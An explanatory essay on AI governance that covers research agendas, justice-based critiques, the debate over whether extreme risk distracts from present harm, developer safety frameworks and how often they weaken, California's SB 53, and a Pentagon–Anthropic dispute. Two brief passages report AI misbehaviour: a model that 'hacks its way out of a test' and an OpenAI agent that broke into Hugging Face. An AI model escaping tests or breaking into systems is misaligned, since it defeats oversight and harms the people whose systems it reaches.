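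He proposes "scalable governance", which is work on pressing problems that will also be relevant to later, more extreme ones. He takes the idea from AI safety, where researchers first relied on thought experiments about superintelligence and later added experiments on existing systems to look for methods that would still work on more capable ones. Scalable governance is also part of his answer to the charge that concern about future risks distracts from present harms.

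A duty on developers to warn customers before replacing a model would be a good candidate, because it would let a hospital repeat its tests now and would matter more as people came to depend on more capable systems. The hospital's order to ignore the triage score for patients over 80 helps those patients but probably offers few lessons about advanced AI.

It can be hard to tell in advance which measures will still work for more advanced AI. For example, doctors can audit a triage score by checking it against what happened to the patient, but the same kind of audit might fail for an AI system whose work no human expert can follow.

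### Strategy, policy and the branches of the field

People in this tradition use several overlapping names for their work. Matthijs Maas collected definitions of the main ones in a survey for the Institute for Law & AI. "AI strategy" usually means the study of big-picture questions, such as whether access to AI should be narrow or wide and which research should come first. The survey's definitions of "AI policy" centre on concrete measures, and those of "AI governance" are broader.

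A researcher who argues that a few closely supervised companies should build the most capable models is doing strategy. A licensing rule that puts the idea into effect is policy. Governance includes the rule, the licensing office and the companies' habits.

Three narrower names are harder to separate:

| Term | What the name emphasises | Definition in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI governance | The size of AI's effects | Governance of any AI, near or distant, that could affect the long-term future |
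| Long-term AI governance | When the effects occur | The same wording |
| Longtermist AI governance | The motive for the work | Work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects |

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermist AI governance is work motivated by that view, whereas transformative AI governance is defined by its subject. A civil servant who drafts rules on dangerous models because she fears an accident next year may be doing transformative AI governance, but not longtermist AI governance.

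Maas suggests a broader definition that covers existing as well as future systems. Under it, the field studies and shapes governance so that people can "choose the role of advanced AI systems" and then manage the transition. The word "choose" improves on Dafoe's wording, which seems to take the transition for granted by describing the field only as navigating it. A choice could include building some systems late or not at all.

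Maas's companion review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), sorts the research by whether it clarifies the problems, identifies options or makes concrete proposals. It also found that the field's different research programmes were unclear to people both inside and outside it.

### What people in this tradition do

*A map to navigate AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 17 activities. They fall into roughly five kinds of work:

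| Kind of work | Activities |
|---|---|
| Research and advice | Big-picture strategy; applied research; policy recommendations |
| Persuasion | Lobbying and advocacy; coalitions across an industry; coalitions inside a company |
| Making rules | Legislation; regulations and official guidance; technical standards; industry norms |
| Work inside companies | Corporate governance; compliance; public relations; quality assurance; management of AI development |
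| Checking | Enforcement and verification; evaluation of policies |

The map connects these activities through three pathways, all of which lead to the people who build AI. In the first, "hard governance", researchers identify a problem, advisers turn the findings into recommendations, and advocates take them to lawmakers. Regulators and standards bodies add detail to the resulting law. Compliance staff turn it into company procedures, which change how developers work, and outside inspectors check the records. In the second pathway, companies agree on norms among themselves. In the third, employees or investors press their own company to change.

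Most of the activities on this list would be familiar to someone who works on medicines or banking. This tradition differs mainly in how its members choose their problems. *A summary of current work in AI governance* cites Sam Clarke's description of the field, in which strategy research sets the priorities for everything else. People also move between activities. Dafoe, for example, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him.

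The map omits some important work, including military and national-security governance, trade and supply chains, and non-binding international agreements. Its makers said they knew too little about these areas or found them too specific for an overview. That is reasonable for a first sketch, but by Dafoe's argument, several of the omitted areas are where the danger is greatest. A newcomer who used the map to choose a career might overlook them.

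### Is it just another name for AI risk?

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe explained how work in the field could do good. The essay covers risks from a single superintelligent system, from many interacting systems, and from AI as a general-purpose technology. Some of these risks involve misuse or accidents. Others are structural, meaning they arise without any one person being clearly at fault, much as the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl and climate change. A reader raised a basic objection in the comments on the essay.

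The reader doubted that all this belonged in one category. One person might work on a crash programme to build superintelligence, and another on policies to protect equality as ordinary AI spreads. The reader thought grouping them together made the subject more confusing. The definition seemed to cover all of AI risk, or perhaps "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk".

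Another commenter gave two reasons for keeping the broad category for now. The problems call for overlapping expertise, so studying how states developed nuclear weapons may help with several of them. It was also too early to specialise, because nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing. The first reader replied that studying nuclear history would help little with inequality. The commenter agreed that the field should define subfields over time, and called the "non-technical stuff" version "basically my favourite definition", while admitting that negative definitions are not very satisfactory. The commenter then offered a positive definition that combined a descriptive and a normative part, much as Dafoe's does. The first reader remained unconvinced but accepted that a common label was useful.

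Forecasting AI progress and assessing the cost of safe systems form the first cluster of Dafoe's agenda, so "non-technical" describes his field poorly. The objection is otherwise largely right about the definition, which sets a goal but gives little guidance on which work serves it. The reply about specialising later also weakens as the field matures and people learn more about which problems are urgent.

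The essay itself contains a better defence. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as expertise, contacts and advisers whom decision-makers trust. His example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, which depended on details and personalities that nobody could have planned for. If future decisions about AI are like that, a community with many kinds of expert is worth having, even if its members' subjects have little in common. However, this argument justifies a network of people more clearly than it justifies a single field of study.

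### The model behind the triage tool

In the hospital case, this view shifts attention from the triage tool to the general-purpose model it runs on. A researcher in this tradition would ask what else the model can do, whether competition from close rivals is leading its developer to shorten safety tests, and whether the developer is using the model to build its successor. Many other products may rely on the same model, so one fault could affect hospitals and banks in several countries at once.

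Dafoe's questions about institutional fit also have different answers for the tool and the model. The table applies these questions to the medical device regulator in the hospital's country, assuming the developer is abroad.

| What the authority needs | For the triage tool | For the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| The right territory | Yes, because the hospital is in its country | Doubtful |
| The right subject | Yes, because the tool is a medical device | Only where the model affects the device |
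| Legitimacy | Fairly strong, through national law | Weak, because most people affected live elsewhere |
| Technical competence | It can judge clinical evidence | It probably cannot test whether the model would help someone make a weapon |
| Organisational competence | It has procedures for assessment and recall | It would need new ones |
| Influence | It can take the tool off the market | Limited, if hospitals are a small part of the developer's business |

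The EU's AI Office fits the model better, though its powers cover only the EU market. People who share Dafoe's concerns would focus mostly on closing such gaps, which would become more dangerous as AI systems become more capable.

They would probably put less effort into studying why the tool performs poorly for patients over 80. The cause may lie in the vendor's training records and have little to do with the developer. To find it, someone would have to examine the records of past triage decisions, and nothing in the 2018 agenda would lead a researcher to start there.

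## AI governance as a question of justice and power

Other researchers would start with the hospital's old triage records. They would ask which patients staff had kept waiting too long before the hospital bought any software, and who made money when a vendor turned those decisions into a product. In their view, AI governance should begin with the people AI affects and the people who own and profit from it, and only then turn to the system or the model.

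Several groups share this starting point. Scholars of science and technology studies examine how social choices shape technology. Critical legal scholars ask whom the law serves in practice, and how much a right helps someone who cannot enforce it. Research institutes such as AI Now, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), all based in the United States, study how AI affects workers and communities.

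### Beyond repairing the system

Computer scientists often treat injustice as a fault in a model that they can correct, for example by adjusting the model until it makes mistakes equally often for two groups. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, surveyed criticisms of such repairs from philosophy, feminist studies, critical race studies, law and other fields. A repair of this kind could miss other injustices, since a lender might equalise its errors between two districts and still charge ruinous interest in both.

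*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) traces the injustice of algorithms to the power structures around them. Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024), in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, argue that technical corrections will always lag behind new inequities while companies put profit first. They also doubt that more regulatory oversight would be enough, because it does not encourage developers to build things that benefit disadvantaged people. They want designers and regulators to ask marginalised communities what they need, and then build it.

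Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) focus mainly on ownership in *Artificial Power*, a report from AI Now. They think people spend too much time on whether ChatGPT is useful and too little on whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They write that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", to determine who gets resources and opportunities.

In June 2025 they also described AI as a technology without a consistent revenue stream, which is now out of date. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it lost slightly more than that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). But the argument about power never depended on weak sales, because the companies that own AI become harder to challenge if it works and sells well.

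### Workers, land, ownership and refusal

This view includes people whom other accounts of AI governance tend to leave out, such as workers managed by AI and workers who help produce it. Brennan and colleagues argue that software for managing staff makes jobs less stable and less safe, while the gains go to companies. In the Ford School's *Prioritizing equity among the great challenges of AI, says Parthasarathy*, Parthasarathy points to the poorly paid workers, often in low-income countries, who label data and sort through violent social media posts. A hospital could work through every function of the NIST framework without learning how much these workers were paid.

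AI also takes up land, water and electricity. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, give the example of a local government deciding whether to approve an AI data centre. The centre would bring construction jobs and tax revenue, but it would also strain the water and power supply of people who never chose to live beside it. Under a disclosure rule, the state could know exactly how much the centre consumes while residents still had nowhere to complain.

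*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) explains why ownership matters even to people who never deal with the owners. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure limits which capabilities anyone can build, and capability makes higher productivity possible without guaranteeing it. Whoever controls the early steps can set the terms for everyone further along. Herrera takes this idea of "structural power" from the political economist Susan Strange. The framework is conceptual, and the paper uses Spain and Chile to illustrate it rather than test it. Still, the framework describes the hospital's position well. If the large developer raises its prices or retires the model, the hospital can pay or look for another tool, which probably depends on another large developer.

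A further concern is the right to refuse an AI system, which people can't exercise if they don't know the system is being used. Brennan and colleagues complain that powerful organisations often use AI on people who have no chance to opt out. In 2024 the US government told federal agencies to give people notice of certain AI uses and a way to opt out, along with human review and appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the April 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out.

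### Niti and nyaya in North Carolina

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used two Sanskrit words to distinguish two ideas of justice. *Niti* is about correct rules and institutions, and *nyaya* is about justice as people actually experience it. A country can have well-designed courts that poor people can't afford to use.

Gaikwad and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, used the distinction to study how their state governs the AI its agencies use. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They spoke to five in April and June 2026, before the state published its AI roadmap in July, and to the other four between July and 8 September. They interviewed no one twice, so they can't tell from the interviews whether anyone's thinking changed.

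The researchers began with a list of themes drawn from Sen and from two theorists of policymaking, Deborah Stone and Charles Lindblom. They added Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality" after the early interviews, because members kept describing decisions they had to make with too little time, knowledge and staff. Two researchers then applied the list to the transcripts. The team also developed 13 codes from what members had said, such as "inevitability of AI", "trust as precondition" and "symbolic policy". Agreement between coders on these codes, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team used language models to help code 49 public documents from 19 states, but did not use them on the interviews.

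Members explained the roadmap through four lines of reasoning:

- AI is coming whether or not anyone likes it.
- States are competing, and "the first states to organize" will win.
- The technology is too uncertain for a long-term plan.
- People have to trust the state's approach before anything else can happen.

All four favour measures that a governor can adopt quickly and the public can see. An inventory of AI systems is one such measure, and an existing office can maintain it. A complaints process with real authority needs new staff, legal definitions and usually a vote in the legislature, and it is mostly useful after something has gone wrong.

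The state's rules reflect the same preference. Agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people the systems may affect. But the document that requires notice also says that it creates no enforceable right. A benefits claimant can still appeal a decision through county and state hearings and then in court. The researchers found no rule in force that lets the claimant demand to know whether AI was involved, challenge its part in the decision or have its mistake corrected. They call this "visibility-first governance", because the state can see its systems before the people affected can do anything about them.

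The strongest remedies in the documents are for harms with an obvious wrongdoer. North Carolina has made it a felony to create AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors, and people depicted in altered private images can sue. When the possible wrongdoer is a state agency, the documents mostly contain recommendations.

Some members recognised that people were missing from the process. One called the average North Carolinian "the big gap". Another said it had included no community voices or activists, and nobody to represent areas that might get data centres. A third heard from vendors more often than from constituents.

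The researchers warn that inventories and a public roadmap could win the state trust before it offers any protection, and that legislators might then assume the problem was solved. They present this as a risk to test and do not say that it has happened. One way to test it is to check what the state does by the roadmap's deadlines, which are December 2026 for a public feedback channel and March 2027 for disclosure of AI in benefits decisions. If the feedback channel names an office that can act on complaints, the inventories and roadmap were probably just first steps toward protection.

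Nyaya is justice as people live it, but the study interviewed no residents, a gap it acknowledges. It looked instead at whether notice, complaint and correction were available. That is a sensible substitute while policy is still taking shape, but a complaints office can be useless, and an agency can treat people well without one. The interviews are good evidence of how nine officials explained their choices, but weak evidence of how benefits claimants fare.

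### Power-sharing liberalism

Gaikwad and colleagues ask what people can do about a decision that affects them. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, calling for people to share in deciding what the technology is for.

Allen and colleagues base their "power-sharing liberalism" on the view that technology ought to advance human flourishing, which requires individual autonomy. They argue that autonomy requires democratic government, because people live under shared rules and are not fully free unless they help make them. Autonomy also requires an economic position from which people can act, which in their view includes more power-sharing between workers and the owners of capital.

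Liberals distinguish negative liberties, such as protection from interference with one's body, property or speech, from positive liberties, such as voting and holding office. Allen and colleagues think that current AI rules mainly protect negative liberties. For example, a privacy law can stop a company from misusing a patient's records without giving the patient any say over whether hospitals use AI for triage. By this standard, the absence of ordinary residents from North Carolina's council is a loss in itself, even if the council gives good advice.

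The proposal includes six tasks for governments. Three are defensive: preventing harm, blocking malicious users, and keeping emerging capabilities under human control. The other three are steering technology towards public goods, building up people's skills, and strengthening democracy's capacity to steer. The journal version, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), turns these tasks into 17 recommendations.

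Allen and colleagues also separate risks that come from a system's capabilities from risks that come from its interaction with the people around it. Software that advises judges on bail may repeat racial bias in its training data, which is a capability risk. The interaction risk is that judges come to rely on it and the public loses respect for the courts. The triage tool poses both kinds of risk, because it copies old mistakes and may make nurses less attentive.

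"Flourishing" means different things to different people, so a government that steers technology towards it could impose its own idea of a good life. The emphasis on autonomy and democracy partly addresses this worry by letting citizens decide much of what flourishing means. But a majority could vote for a cheap system that works badly for a minority, so the framework also needs the negative liberties.

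### Whose concerns become global concerns

If people should help make the rules they live under, the same ought to apply between countries. Several scholars argue that the usual definitions of AI's risks reflect the worries of rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy parties in the global North for putting extreme risks first. It argues that this framing draws more investment into the digital economy while injustices with colonial roots continue. The paper does not dismiss extreme risks entirely. But it also argues that the usual focus on immediate harms fails to capture what AI could do in the global South, and predicts that misinformation will do more damage there. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models.

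Herrera adds the economic complaint that a country outside the leading group may use AI widely but control none of the finance, computing power or supply chains behind it. Its regulator can set conditions for using a model but has little influence over what developers build.

However, these critics and AI Now don't all want the same thing. Brennan and colleagues call for rejecting the industry's current path of building ever larger systems. Many delegates at the Bridgetown summit wanted more computing power for their countries, and members of North Carolina's council worried that rural and low-income residents might be left without access to AI. Appeals to justice can support both a right to refuse AI and a right to have access to it, and communities that have been offered neither may disagree about which matters more.

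Extreme risks from AI also threaten poorer countries. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would probably do the most damage where health systems are weakest. Poorer countries therefore have their own reasons to care about such risks, and a good claim to a larger part in deciding what to do about them.

### Does extreme risk distract from present harm?

Critics often go further and say that attention to extreme risk comes at the expense of people AI already harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. On this view, talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing unlikely catastrophes cannot go to reducing present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, has described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people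 who are investing heavily in AI companies.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of Data & Society ask whose suffering the field of AI safety counts as catastrophe and whose it counts as mere bias. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humanity.

One study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Direct harms to society appeared in 78% of the ethics papers but 11% of the safety papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none of them named Black communities.

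Part of that contrast follows from the definitions. The researchers defined ethics as work on harms to people and groups, and safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Each paper could go in only one category, so a paper on racial harm from a language model would tend to count as ethics. The growth of safety research doesn't show that it reduced work on ethics, because the yearly number of papers nearly tripled over the period. The safety frameworks that leading developers publish show more directly that definitions matter. According to Silva and Oduro, most have no threshold at which discrimination would oblige the company to act. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

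The fullest reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. They break the argument into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, public debate about the future instead of the present, and laws aimed at AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether the effect would draw attention from present harms. They accept that investment soared, but argue that the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. On legislation, they point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

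The Californian example is out of date, since the state passed Senate Bill 53 a year later. Critics now have a better example in the EU, which delayed its rules on AI in hiring and credit but not those on general-purpose models. We would expect this if the distraction argument were right, but late standards and guidance are enough to explain the delay.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on public opinion with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than their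 concern about catastrophe. In one experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

These results count against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. They provide little evidence about research grants, regulators' time or legislation, where the distraction argument is more plausible. When the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, testing whether a model could help build a weapon left them less time for other work. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs of this kind may exist.

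Allen and colleagues treat the choice between present and future harms as an organisational problem rather than a philosophical one. Existing agencies could deal with present harms, and a new agency or task force could watch for dangerous capabilities. A legislature would still have to decide how to split funding between the two tasks.

Some measures serve both ethics and safety. An incident-reporting rule, for example, could reveal both a model that discriminates and one that hacks its way out of a test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that ethics and safety researchers share concerns about transparency and weak governance, though they seldom work together. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety research has also broadened in response to its critics. The line between present and speculative harm has moved since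 July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, an incident far short of extinction but one that affected real people's systems.

### Can justice be a requirement?

Roytburg and Miller use the term "scoping argument" for the claim that calls for justice or inclusion often lack the detail people need to change how they design or train a model. For example, an engineer told to make a triage tool "just" may reasonably ask what to change in the code.

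Many demands for justice in AI governance concern institutions, where they can be quite exact. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest four questions to ask of any rule or plan: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where people can complain, and who has the authority to correct it. Legislators can write the answers into law. Colorado's new AI statute, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, though only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

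Some demands can also become technical tests that an engineer can work with. If the hospital's board had applied its 5% limit to every age group, not just to the overall average, the tool would have failed because of its results for patients over 80.

But a test by age group would not show who should have set the limit, or whether the hospital needed the tool. The scoping argument is a fair criticism of anyone who offers only the word "justice", but it is much weaker against people who make specific demands of a board or a legislature.

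### Who had a say in the triage tool

Applied to the hospital, the four questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Emergency patients, above all those over 80, and the nurses who work with the score |
| What harm does somebody track? | Rankings that were too low, by age |
| Where can a person complain? | Nurses have a reporting channel; patients have the general complaints office, regulators and the courts |
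| Who can correct it? | The chief medical officer can tell nurses to ignore the score, but only the vendor can repair the tool |

The hospital knows about the problem for patients over 80 because someone looked at age. It may have no records that would reveal a similar problem for poor patients or for an ethnic minority. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm widely used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. It used past spending as a measure of need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The triage tool also learned from past decisions, so there is good reason to check it for similar problems.

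A patient who waits too long will find it hard to contest the score, or even to discover that there was one. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", but here a nurse makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient might therefore have a case if they could find out that the nurses always followed the score.

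Because triage puts patients in order, someone who opted out of the tool could still wait behind people whom it had ranked too high. A meaningful refusal would probably have to be collective and come before the hospital signed the contract.

At that stage, the board decided to buy. The vendor and the large developer earn money from the tool, and the hospital hopes for shorter waits, but patients suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* recommends that affected people help set the overall agenda for AI in health care. Earlier projects typically invited them to help with data or the design of an application. In this case, patients would have joined the discussion while the hospital could still choose to spend the money on more nurses.

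They might have chosen the tool anyway, especially if it shortened the wait for most of them. A patients' panel can also be unrepresentative, and very old or very ill people are among the least likely to sit on one. The board would have had to seek them out, perhaps through their families or care homes, and show them the results for patients over 80 before asking what they thought.

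## Do a company's own rules count as governance?

Suppose the hospital's board had applied its 5% limit to every age group, learned that the triage tool ranked 12% of urgent patients over 80 too low, and raised the limit to 15%. The tool would have passed, and nobody outside the hospital would have had to agree or even hear about the change. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether a rule that the hospital can change on its own governs the hospital at all. They have the same disagreement about leading AI developers' safety frameworks, where a failure could harm people who never used the product.

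### Two tests for governance

One view, based on the broad definitions of governance, is that anything that reliably shapes conduct counts. Suppose a developer requires two engineers to approve any copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the engineers always obey, the rule protects the model as well as a statute would, and the company can adopt it quickly. Company rules can also cover areas where there is little law, such as models still in training.

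On the opposing view, rules that a company can rewrite alone do not govern it, because governance requires someone outside the company who can hold it to account. Under a widely used 2007 definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, accountability means that one party has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and that the party may face consequences. Since the two-engineer rule has no such forum, people who hold this view would call it good management rather than governance. They accept that such rules can change behaviour, but they worry that a company has most reason to drop a rule when obeying it is expensive, which is also when the rule matters most.

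Sceptics overstate their case if they argue only that companies can rewrite their own rules. Parliaments rewrite laws too, and the EU remained a source of AI governance after it postponed its rules on high-risk systems. But legislators have to change laws in public, and voters and courts can respond. The sceptics' stronger argument is about who can demand an explanation and act on it.

A middle position holds that private rules become governance once a company discloses them, lets outsiders audit them or becomes legally answerable for them. These conditions differ a good deal in strength:

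| Rule | Who can change it | Who can check | What may follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished company rule | The company | Its own staff | Whatever the company decides |
| Published framework with no law behind it | The company | Researchers and journalists, using public evidence | Bad publicity, lost staff or customers |
| Framework under California's SB 53 | The company, if it publishes the new text and a justification | The state's attorney general | A civil penalty |
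| Framework under the EU's code of practice | The company, if it sends the AI Office the update | The AI Office | Fines, if the company has also breached the AI Act |

In every row, the company can still change the rule.

### What a safety framework contains

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that had published a framework for catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are narrower than those from NIST and ISO, which apply to any organisation's AI.

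In a framework, a developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to test for them, and states what it will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of many frameworks as "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer must protect the weights against theft and block dangerous answers before release. Developers commonly test a model once before adding safeguards. After adding them, they assess the remaining risk or write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

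Amazon's framework covers cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk. Low- and medium-risk models can be deployed under the company's ordinary responsible AI programme, while high- and critical-risk models need further review and safeguards.

The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. A strict threshold therefore gives outsiders limited assurance unless they can see how the developer tested the model.

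### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which has no pause commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the new version also turns some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including a level of security that the research organisation RAND designed to stop most operations by leading state hackers.

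GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The company added Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk rather than one model at a time, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company's reason was competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the same problem as the testing race between two countries, in which the one that tests alone gets the worst result. It is a serious argument for changing the policy, but it also supports the sceptics, because it means that a company's own rules cannot be relied on to hold when its rivals have none. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

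*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the revision, denies that Anthropic broke a promise. It argues that the policy had always allowed for revision and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the old policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic employees had never described it in conversation as depending on what rivals did.

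Both accounts can be true, because a policy can contain an exit clause that few readers notice or expect the company to use. But the clause weakens the claim that the old policy governed Anthropic, because Anthropic itself judged whether the clause's conditions were met.

### How often frameworks get weaker

Zhu measured how common such changes are by collecting the public versions of all twelve frameworks and tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, or if it changed who had to act or what the company would disclose. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

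Eight of the pairs came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or its general type, without the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

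Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In their accounts of the changes, developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Zhu found 56 weakenings, four strengthenings and 26 additions. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments, but its account did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

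Small changes in wording can make a company's rules harder for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but removed the figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates". An outsider could have tested a model against the old wording, at least roughly. The new wording leaves much more to the company's judgment, though its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

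*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these are included, weakenings make up slightly under half of all material changes. The count also gives a trivial commitment the same weight as a promise to pause. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The other coders were versions of Claude, so Anthropic's own models helped to assess its policy. Two of these models checked a sample of fifty commitments and produced somewhat lower figures, but they still classed most material changes as not fully announced and most changes to existing commitments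 as weakenings.

This is good evidence that published frameworks are unstable, but it does not show how staff behave. A company might loosen its framework and still test its models as carefully as before, or keep a strict framework that its engineers ignore.

### California makes the frameworks enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly follows the middle position. According to CalMatters' bill summary, it requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a developer that publishes one and then ignores it breaks the law. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

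The law also gives employees a way to alert outsiders. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists whistleblower protections among the law's provisions. A regulator who sees only the public framework may not know that a team skipped a test, but an employee might. Earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

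SB 53 still lets the company write the rule and change it later. A developer that makes a material change has thirty days to publish the new framework and a justification. A company that promises to test models for six weeks and tests for two may have to pay a penalty, but it has probably complied if it first changes its framework to say two weeks and explains why. Enforcement could even encourage vague promises, because a breach of "six weeks" is much easier to prove than a breach of "appropriate testing".

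The EU's code of practice has similar rules on revision. Companies that sign it must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. New York adopted a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the three pending federal bills would go further.

Zhu argues that these duties are the wrong ones, because a justification explains why a framework changed without necessarily listing what changed. Zhu would make developers list every material change and its direction, or publish a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, but the accompanying prose did not clearly identify two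 of them.

So far there is no sign that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. Developers failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in the three pairs completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed since. Eight pairs are too few to measure the law's effect, and most of the later revisions came within months of the law taking effect.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage limits

Developers also write rules for their customers. Unlike a developer bound by its own safety framework, a customer cannot rewrite these rules alone. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, began over such rules.

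Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

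Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the government had made its designations under two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled on one designation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk to national security.

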